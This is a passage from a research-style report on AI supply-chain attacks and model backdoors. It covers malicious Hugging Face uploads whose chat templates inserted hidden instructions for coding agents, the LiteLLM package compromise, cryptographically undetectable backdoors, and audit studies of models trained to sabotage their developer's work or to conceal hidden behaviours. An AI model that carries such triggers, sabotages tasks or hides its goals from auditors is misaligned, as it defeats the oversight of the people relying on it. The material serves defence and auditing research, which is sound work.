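Openness protects people only if someone looks at what is published, and evidence about shared models suggests that few users do. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. All were on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Public code in more than 5,000 projects still referred to 3,757 of them (22.1%). The flagged models also had 419 fine-tuned descendants and appeared in more than 1,200 running applications.

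A flag doesn't prove that anyone has exploited the weakness it marks. But the researchers also analysed recurring patterns in how 1,156 program files used these models, and found no sign that developers had checked where a model came from. The developers had often switched off a security setting or relied on a permissive default. People who miss a public warning about a model are unlikely to search its training data.

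This kind of neglect is more serious for released weights because the developer can't recall them. If researchers find a backdoor in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can replace the model for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but existing copies and models built from them will keep the backdoor until their owners fix or replace them.

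### Malicious uploads

An attacker can skip the training pipeline and upload a harmful model. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a November 2026 scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total. There may be fewer victims than downloads, because one person can download a model several times.

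The attackers used the chat template, a small program that comes with a model and arranges each conversation into the text that the model reads. In one group of models, the template added a hidden instruction for a coding agent when the user's message contained a certain phrase. This works like a backdoor, but the trigger is in readable code instead of the weights, so a scanner can find it without running the model. The other attacker uploaded models with malware hidden in the files and changed the templates days later to use it. Anyone who checked only the templates when the models first appeared would have found nothing wrong.

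Five in 3.27 million is reassuringly few of the kind the scan could detect, but the scan would have missed a backdoor in the weights.

Popularity doesn't show that a repository is safe either. In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. According to *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, the attackers instructed users to run a program that stole their passwords. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated the repository's numbers, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two apparently auto-generated patterns. The company found almost the same malicious program in six repositories under another account, some named after recent models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6.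 Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter. Openness let the attackers publish the repository, but it also let an outside company examine it and report the malware.

### What a signature proves about a model

A digital signature can help users tell a genuine model from an altered copy. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format. The producer's software computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, settings and tokenizer, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signed list with the matching public key. The check fails if any listed file has changed since the signing.

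*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, argues that signing eliminates the risk of a distributor secretly changing a model. But attackers can still sign their own uploads. The fake Privacy Filter could have carried a valid signature from the attacker who made it, and only a user who knew to expect OpenAI's signature would have noticed.

A signature also doesn't show that the model is safe. CoSAI notes that an insider could tamper with a model after training but before the company signs it for publication. It therefore recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. This leaves less time for undetected tampering, but a model with poisoned training data would still get both signatures. Producers can attach signed statements about how they trained a model or how it scored on a test. If a statement turns out to be false, the signature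 shows who made it.

Many people run quantised copies of a model, which store each parameter less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Quantisation changes the weights, so the producer's signature on the original files no longer matches, and the user has to trust whoever made the copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap". A user could check the copy by repeating the conversion, but would then have their own version and no longer need the copy.

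Some distributors have adopted signing. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the standard, worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face among others, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that dedicated tools improved their quality. Publishers who started signing tended to continue. A repository that wants most of its models signed will probably have to require signatures or add them for its users.

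### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can also alter the ordinary software that models depend on. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use more than 100 AI services through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that these were online for about 40 minutes, but that anyone who installed or upgraded the package over a period of more than five hours may be affected. The library had been downloaded more than 480 million times, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply chain attack*.

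The attackers got in through Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to look for weaknesses in their software. The project's build system always installed the latest version of Trivy without checking its integrity, and a malicious version stole the project's credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the attackers then used an exposed access token to publish the two releases of LiteLLM. These contained malware that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets from the machines that installed them. At an AI company, stolen cloud keys could give attackers an insider's access to training data and saved models.

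Reading LiteLLM's public code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers uploaded their packages straight to PyPI and left that code untouched. The project's official Docker image, a ready-made installation, specified exact versions of its dependencies, so customers who used it didn't pick up the new releases and were safe.

The public code did help with the recovery. LiteLLM compared earlier releases with the code they were supposed to contain and published a list of those that matched. Checking a model's weights against its training data is harder, even when both are public. Without a verifiable log of the original training run, an outsider would have to retrain the model at roughly the original cost, and small differences in hardware or software could still produce different weights.

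## Can a backdoor be made impossible to detect?

When an auditor searches a model and finds no backdoor, the model may be clean or the search may have been too weak. Cryptographers have asked whether any search could be strong enough. They usually work by proving that no efficient procedure can do a task, assuming that some well-studied mathematical problem is hard. For backdoors, the answer depends on how the attacker gained access to the model.

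### A dishonest trainer

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications that the company has never seen. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the amount. The company could then sell approvals. It controls the training itself, so it has far more power than someone who plants text on web pages.

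To define "undetectable", the researchers compare the company's model with one from an honest trainer who used the agreed method. Suppose someone flips a coin, hands an auditor one of the two models and asks which it is. A guess is right half the time. The models are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing. In symbols, for every efficient test A and every constant *c*,

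|P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags an honest model)| < 1/nᶜ

once *n* is large enough. Here *n* is a security parameter, comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, and a test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. An auditor with unlimited time could still succeed by trying every possible key, but with a long key nobody could wait for the result.

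The researchers give one construction that defeats an auditor with black-box access and another that defeats an auditor with white-box access.

### A trigger that only its maker can produce

The black-box construction uses a digital signature. As with signed models, a private key produces signatures and a public key checks them. The dishonest trainer builds the check into the model:

1. The model treats one part of each input as a message and another part, such as the insignificant digits, as a possible signature on that message.
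2. It runs the signature check alongside its ordinary computation.
3. If the check fails, the model gives its ordinary answer. If the check succeeds, the backdoor sets the answer.

Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and nobody can forge one without the private key. The bank could therefore query the model for years without finding an input on which it differs from the clean version. Reading the model's code wouldn't help the bank find one either.

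This works for any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Customers who buy altered applications can't work out how to make new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any neural network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights) leaves it unchanged. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that nothing happened, but the researchers add that most natural versions of the signature backdoor also resist this kind of training.

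### Hiding from an auditor who has the weights

An auditor who reads the code might notice the signature check, which a loan model doesn't need. A neural network can run such a check in only four layers, so the check might be hard to spot inside a large network, but the researchers don't prove this.

Their white-box construction applies to a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, in which the trainer fills the first layer with random numbers, never changes them, and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer uses the same procedure and the agreed data, but draws the first-layer numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. The numbers look random to anyone who doesn't know the pattern, but someone who does can add it to an input and reverse the model's decision.

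An efficient test that could tell these numbers from truly random ones could also be used to solve certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices (regular grids of points). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and new encryption standards depend on this being true. A second version of the backdoor, for another type of one-layer network, relies on the difficulty of finding a small group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

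| | Signature check | Tampered random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| What the auditor can examine | The model's answers | The weights and training data as well |
| Hard problem assumed | Reversing a one-way function | Lattice problems, or finding a hidden group in a network |
| Can others copy the trigger? | No | Yes, after seeing one input before and after the change |
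| Does it survive further training? | It can | Unknown |

A trainer who hides the lattice version of the white-box backdoor in a model gains no advantage from it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that outsiders without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the trainer's.

Their own construction does give the trainer an advantage, and it covers networks with many layers. It hides the backdoor even from an auditor with unlimited computing power, because backdoored and honest models follow nearly the same probability distribution. The first layer must again consist of fixed random numbers and must compress the input, and the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The trainer can then change an input considerably while barely changing the model's output.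 This could, for example, hide a forbidden image from a filter.

In small tests on a single layer, the trainer's change moved the output hundreds of millions of times less than the best change found by three standard algorithms. But Bogdanov and colleagues say their proof of undetectability no longer holds for backdoors this strong, although they suspect no efficient test would find them. The proof's guarantees are also weak when the first layer compresses its input only slightly, because the possible difference between honest and backdoored models grows roughly with √(m/n), where the layer turns *n* input numbers into *m*. A strong guarantee needs a value near zero, but the value is about 0.57 for their image model, which turns 784 pixels into 256 numbers.

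None of these networks resembles a modern language model, whose developer trains every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) comes closer to ordinary practice by extending the hidden-pattern approach to pretrained image classifiers. For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) use indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and note that even the "honest" models in that work must contain scrambled circuits.

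Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They aimed to create an "unelicitable" backdoor, which a defender can't trigger even with access to the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that this doesn't make the backdoor fully undetectable to someone who can inspect the weights. An auditor might notice computations that ordinary training would not produce, even if they can't find out what those computations do.

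### What poisoned data can and can't hide

Someone who poisons training data can't choose the model's random numbers or write a signature check into its weights. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this limits how well such an attacker can hide the trigger.

The attacker in this analysis has a secret rule that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers. The model gets information about the rule only from the labels of the poisoned examples, which show whether each input is paired with the malicious response or an ordinary one. If the attack works, the trained model gives the malicious response to nearly all new triggers and to almost nothing else. Anyone can then classify an input by running the model and checking for that response. The training procedure has therefore learned the secret rule from the attacker's examples, and a defender with the same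 number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure.

Kaneko's lemma puts this in symbols. Let *S* be the labelled examples, Train(*S*) the resulting model, and B a check that returns 1 if a model gives the malicious response to input *x* and 0 if it doesn't. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a classifier for the secret rule. If the model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and wrongly responds to a share ε₀ of other inputs, *h* is wrong on at most the larger of the two shares.

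If an efficient method can learn the backdoor's rule from examples, the defender can learn it too. If not, training can't learn it either, and the backdoor won't work on new triggers. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because a white-box defender can read a key that arrives with the input, and a key stored in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four open-weight chatbots of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and kept the remainder after dividing by 1,024. A remainder of 512 or more made the list a trigger.

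In the easy version, all but one of the weights were zero, so only one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained a model to produce a fixed phrase on triggers, and the defender used the same number of examples to train a copy of the same starting model to identify triggers by answering yes or no. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models on new inputs, where guessing scores 50%.

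| Trigger examples | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49–52% | 48–54% | 49–51% | 49–51% |
| 100 | 53–62% | 51–59% | 48–51% | 49–51% |
| 1,000 | 68–83% | 67–79% | 49–52% | 50–52% |
| 10,000 | 86–94% | 85–93% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right, but they had memorised many of them and learned nothing that applied to new inputs. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning fails on such a rule. A specialised algorithm might still be able to learn it, because a list of 16 numbers is too short for real cryptographic security.

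Kaneko also tried three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attackers' accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defenders' was 84%, 80% and 88%. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but the patterns were no harder for a defender to learn than for the attacker to install.

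### Where the trigger examples come from

The attacker can write trigger examples at will, but the defender has to find them. If a trigger appears in one of every million requests to a deployed model, the defender would have to examine about 250 million requests to see 250 triggers. The defender would also have to recognise the malicious response each time, which is difficult if the response is code with a subtle flaw.

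A defender who has collected hundreds of triggers already knows that the model has a backdoor. Kaneko's result would help that defender block new triggers that follow the same rule, which is useful against an attacker who keeps inventing them. The result doesn't help anyone notice the backdoor. Kaneko states that reconstructing the rule is a separate task from detecting a backdoor, setting it off once, or removing it.

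In one experiment, the defender started without known triggers. The attacker's rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. The defender used a search program called Piccolo to propose likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model to label them. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed even when the defender had 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact phrase that the backdoor produced, which a real defender often would not know.

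The lemma also leaves out some kinds of poisoning. It assumes that the poisoned inputs resemble those on which the backdoor will later work, and it excludes inputs that the attacker has optimised using the secret. The declarations in Hu and colleagues' agent study seem to fall outside it, since they don't resemble the requests in which the trigger later appears. But anyone who found a declaration could read the rule in it without having to learn the rule.

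### Checking one input at a time

A defender who could recognise a trigger when it arrived might not need to find it in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks an honest function, receives a trigger chosen at random, and builds an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the honest one on all but a small share ε of inputs. The defender then receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

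Choosing the trigger at random helps the defender. The researchers say that the attacker could otherwise too easily insert an undetectable backdoor.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can test an input for the backdoor by majority vote. They label a sample of random inputs with the suspect function, fit a new function to the sample, and check whether the two functions agree on the input in question. They repeat this with fresh samples and go with the majority result. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an affected input, so most of the new functions are fitted to samples that contain none.

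The samples must still be large enough to teach the task. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defence becomes reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension. This measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs its functions can label in every possible way. A more flexible class needs more examples to learn, so the backdoor has more chances to get into each sample.

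Whether defenders with limited time can detect a backdoor depends on the kind of function it is hidden in. If an efficient method can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists. Some classes are even easier to defend than to learn. One example is decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. When inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them has to involve an unusually long series of questions, so the defender can look for one by counting the questions each input goes through.

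If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, the defender does essentially no better than chance against general circuits, which can represent any efficient computation. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under these assumptions no efficient defence can work for every network an attacker might build. This is a worst-case result, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction. Kaneko notes that a poisoner, unlike the attacker in this game, never chooses the function directly.

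### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The method grew out of work from the 1980s on correcting programs that are right most of the time.

The simplest case is a model that should compute a linear function *f*, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose the inputs are whole numbers that wrap around, like the hours on a clock. To find f(x), the defender picks a random number *r*, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

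f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If an attacker has made the model wrong on *x*, querying it on *x* directly will fail every time. But *r* and *x* + *r* are each random, whatever *x* the attacker chose. If the model errs on 1% of all inputs, each of the two queries has a 1% chance of error, so the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. The defender can repeat this with a new random *r* each time and take the majority answer. Three votes reduce the chance of error to at most about 0.12%, and five reduce it to about 0.008%.

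The defender can check that the model's overall error rate is low by testing it on random examples with known answers. The defender doesn't need to see the model's weights or decide whether it contains a backdoor.

This simple version fails for measurements with a limited range, because *x* + *r* may fall outside the range and its distribution depends on *x*. Goldwasser and colleagues choose two random points on a line through *x* so that each point on its own is uniformly random. They use the line through the model's two answers to estimate the value at *x*, then take the median over many repetitions. With this method, small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the number of input variables. For polynomials of degree *d*, the method needs *d* + 1 points and the errors can grow much faster.

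This depends on a known rule that connects the correct answer for one input to the correct answers for others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers have no such structure, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting fresh examples, so the defender might as well train a new model. Nobody knows of a suitable rule for language. For example, a defender can't add a random email to the one that needs summarising, get summaries of the mixture and the random email, and subtract one from the other. Open-ended requests also have many acceptable answers, so it is unclear what the majority vote should count. The researchers call their results preliminary and hope to find broader classes of real-world data with the structure they need.

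A cruder alternative is to add random noise to each input and average the model's answers, which disrupts triggers that depend on tiny changes. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that this works if the defender knows how large those changes can be. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

### Untrusted trainers and tainted data

Someone who buys a model from an untrusted trainer can't rule out a backdoor by testing the model. If the buyer can only query it, the signature construction defeats every efficient test, for any kind of classifier. A buyer who also has the weights is better placed, since nobody has proved that a practical backdoor can be completely hidden in an ordinary language model. But nobody has proved that it can't be, and the work of Draguns and colleagues suggests that a buyer could find something suspicious without learning what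 triggers it.

A record of the data and training steps isn't enough for a buyer to rule out a backdoor, because in the white-box construction the trainer uses the agreed data and method and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer supply those numbers, that the trainer prove they were drawn properly, or that several independent servers generate them together. These remedies suit a buyer who knows how to train the model and only needs someone else's computers. They are much harder to apply when the buyer is also paying for the trainer's expertise, because the trainer then chooses the method.

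A developer who trains honestly on poisoned data is in a better position. The attacker hasn't touched the random numbers, the code or the weights, so within the limits of Kaneko's lemma they can't protect the trigger cryptographically. The developer also has the training data, which contains every example the attacker used. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might reveal a trigger even in a model otherwise too obscure to analyse. The developer still has to pick out the poisoned examples or find the trigger some other way. Experiments are needed to show how well practical searches do this and how much effort they take. These advantages disappear if an employee can alter the weights or the training code, because the developer then faces the same problem as the bank.

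## What does it cost to audit a model after release, and what do audits find?

Cryptographic proofs show the worst that a skilled attacker could do, but not how often an auditor with ordinary tools would find a backdoor in an ordinary language model. To measure that, researchers plant hidden behaviours in models and count how many an auditor finds. The number depends heavily on the auditor's access.

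| Access | What the auditor can do | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Set tasks, ask questions and read the replies | Any customer |
| Queries to the model and to its earlier version | Also compare the two models' predictions and replies | A company that ordered the fine-tuning |
| Weights | Also read internal activity and calculate which inputs would change the output | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
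| Weights and training data | Also read the examples and trace a suspicious reply to its source | The developer, or anyone if the model is fully open |

Training data helps auditors most, because it contains the trigger examples they would otherwise have to guess. But organisations often use models from outside suppliers and can't see how those suppliers trained them. The US intelligence research agency IARPA therefore focused its TrojAI programme, which ran for several years from 2020, on searching finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

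### Why an auditor can't test everything

A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, different sequences of three tokens. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 107,000 years. Many triggers are longer than three tokens.

Random testing has a different limit, which is that it only bounds the failure rate on the kinds of request tested. If a model misbehaves on a share *p* of requests, the chance that it passes *n* random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. An auditor who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of the kind tested. But if an attacker has chosen a trigger that never appears in the tests, the model could pass three million of them and still obey the trigger every time.

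Auditors therefore need shortcuts, and each shortcut relies on a guess about what the attacker has done.

### Questioning the model

The most direct way to audit a model is to give it many realistic tasks and look for bad behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An auditor received these and two harmless versions without knowing which was which. Petri, the automated questioning tool also used on the *Phantom Transfer* models, generated about 2,100 test conversations. The auditor identified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed.

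The automated tool alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The conversations with the other two contained clear evidence, including statements that the model intended sabotage, but the tool's overall report omitted it. The average scores didn't expose these two models either, because even the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do.

These sabotaging models were easier to catch than a model with a typical backdoor, because nobody had trained them to hide their behaviour and they misbehaved across a broad class of coding tasks that the auditor knew to examine. But two of them committed blatant sabotage in fewer than 1% of tests on ordinary customers' coding work, so the auditor could detect fairly rare behaviour when examining the right area.

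*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. The researchers gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on 3,000 example conversations and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit to its behaviour, which made 56 models in all.

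An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour.

| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus Petri's results | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
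| Conversation, plus a tool that has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that starts the model's replies for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus a change to internal activity meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second language model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the tool. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than conversation, partly because it underused them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the investigator never tried it. Poor tools hurt the investigation because the "honest" versions often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads.

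The averages combine very different results, depending on how the models were trained. Across all tools, audits succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The average fell to 22.2% for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. An attacker who controls the fine-tuning can choose the combination that is harder to audit.

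Every model in the benchmark had a behaviour to find, so these rates don't show how often the investigator would report a problem in a clean model. Most of the behaviours also appeared across many conversations, unlike a backdoor with a rare trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviour instilled by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops gradually over long training.

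Human auditors did better in an earlier experiment, but on only one model. Sheshadri and colleagues report that Marks and others (2025) asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three teams discovered the aim.

### Searching for the trigger by optimisation

An auditor who has the weights can try to construct a trigger instead of waiting to come across one. For an image classifier, the search works like this:

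1. The auditor chooses an output that an attacker might want and adds a random patch to a set of images.
2. They calculate how a small change to each pixel of the patch would affect the probability of that output.
3. They adjust the patch to raise the probability, and repeat.
4. If a small patch ends up forcing the same output on almost any image, the model may contain a backdoor.

TrojAI tested this approach on a large scale. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams submitted detection software that ran on models they had never seen. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger search was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew. The main alternative was much faster because it looked for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. But it worked best on small models for which the auditor had reference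 copies, and the signs of a backdoor became too faint in large ones.

The search is harder for language models. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, so the calculation in step 2 gives only rough guidance. In step 1, an auditor can try each of a classifier's possible outputs, but a language model has too many to try. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models, and call these models an unsolved security challenge.

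TrojAI provides little evidence on such models. Only 194 of its 19,264 models, or 1%, were large language models, and the biggest had 9 billion parameters. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the test set for the April 2024 round contained 12 models, six of them clean. NIST, which ran the programme's public leaderboard, warns that a score there applies only to the dataset used and doesn't indicate a detector's general quality.

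Detectors raised false alarms throughout the programme, often by mistaking a model's ordinary errors for a backdoor. Some clean models also had "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses learned from accidental patterns in the data, such as a link between cows and grass. Finding one is useful because an attacker could exploit it, but it doesn't show that anybody tampered with the model.

Contestants in a 2023 competition on language models faced the same difficulty. They knew the harmful outputs and had to recover the triggers that the organisers had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was much easier to construct some input that produced the harmful output than to recover the planted trigger. An auditor who finds one such input and trains the model to ignore it may leave the real trigger working.

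### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned examples

Models memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised the examples that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the weights but no training data, and it requires no knowledge of the trigger:

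1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets the model write what follows, using 510 different sampling settings.
2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on 24 simple, unrelated questions. If the replies become nearly identical, it reports a backdoor.

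For backdoors with a fixed output, the score in step 3 is

L = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A measures how strongly the model attends to the fragment while processing the question, H measures how unpredictable its reply is, and D measures how probable its normal reply remains. All three tend to fall when the fragment is a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its reply becomes almost fully predictable, and its normal reply becomes unlikely. The lowest scores are therefore the most suspicious. H also includes penalties for fragments that merely end the reply or make the model repeat one token.

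The researchers tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. In most of the failures, the scanner either failed to distinguish the trigger from other recurring fragments or picked out a piece of the malicious output instead. BAIT, a competing method that tries to reconstruct the malicious output, had a lower detection rate in each of the three model families where it finished. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth family.

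The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but this is only weak evidence of a low false alarm rate. A scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of raising none.

Many backdoors respond to inexact versions of their trigger, which helps the auditor because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact wording. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers. Ordinary clean training had a similar effect in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

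The planted backdoors were unusually easy to memorise. In the fixed-phrase models that the team trained, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger. Someone who plants 250 pages in a web crawl exposes the model to the trigger far less often. The researchers didn't test backdoors planted during pretraining.

Triggers based on meaning are also harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the first step of extraction on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

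### Reading internal activity

A model's internal activity can reveal that it is reacting to a trigger. An auditor can build the simplest detector, a linear probe, by averaging the activity on inputs that set off the backdoor and subtracting the average on other inputs. The difference is a direction, and the auditor measures how far each new input moves the model's activity along it.

Reese and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 for such probes on 40 language models from TrojAI. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. Performance depended mainly on how the evaluators had trained the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the malicious text always came straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later.

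*LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts containing a backdoor trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so an auditor who disabled them could not assume the backdoor was gone.

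Both methods start from examples of the trigger, which an auditor usually doesn't have. They suit a developer who has already found one trigger and wants to monitor for more. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a more realistic case, where the auditor knows what the backdoor does but not what sets it off. They reconstructed the trigger's meaning in toy models, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

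In AuditBench, the investigator had no examples to start from, and white-box tools helped it only modestly. They raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The tools did help with some individual models, such as one that was hostile to AI regulation. The investigator noticed this hostility in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which had picked up features related to government and regulation. With a simpler tool that wrote the start of the model's replies, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

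### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Companies that fine-tune a model they already trust, or pay someone else to do it, can audit the result by checking what has changed. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) tests this kind of audit on an attack that has no trigger phrase. The attacker adds 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, all for one task, such as writing short verse. Whenever the model does that task, it tends to mention a name, place, animal or year chosen by the attacker. A real attacker might use this for hidden advertising.

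The auditor needs no weights, only queries to both versions and the probabilities they give to likely next tokens:

1. The original model continues 4,229 prompts from 141 tasks. Both models then read the same text, and the auditor compares their predictions at each token.
2. The auditor ranks the tasks by the average difference and keeps the top three. The measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two models make identical predictions.
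3. Both models write up to 90 replies for each of these tasks.
4. The auditor flags the fine-tuned model if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its replies and in none of the original's.

The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the attacks it missed were weak. It caught 45 of the 53 models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of replies. It did slightly better on a Qwen model of similar size, at 61 of 108. Among 30 clean models, it wrongly flagged one, which had learned to write "make sure" in most of its summaries of dialogue.

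Comparison with the original keeps false alarms down. When the researchers specified which task to examine but removed that comparison, the method caught 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models. It also flagged at least one task in 28 of the 30 clean models, because ordinary replies to the same task share a lot of wording.

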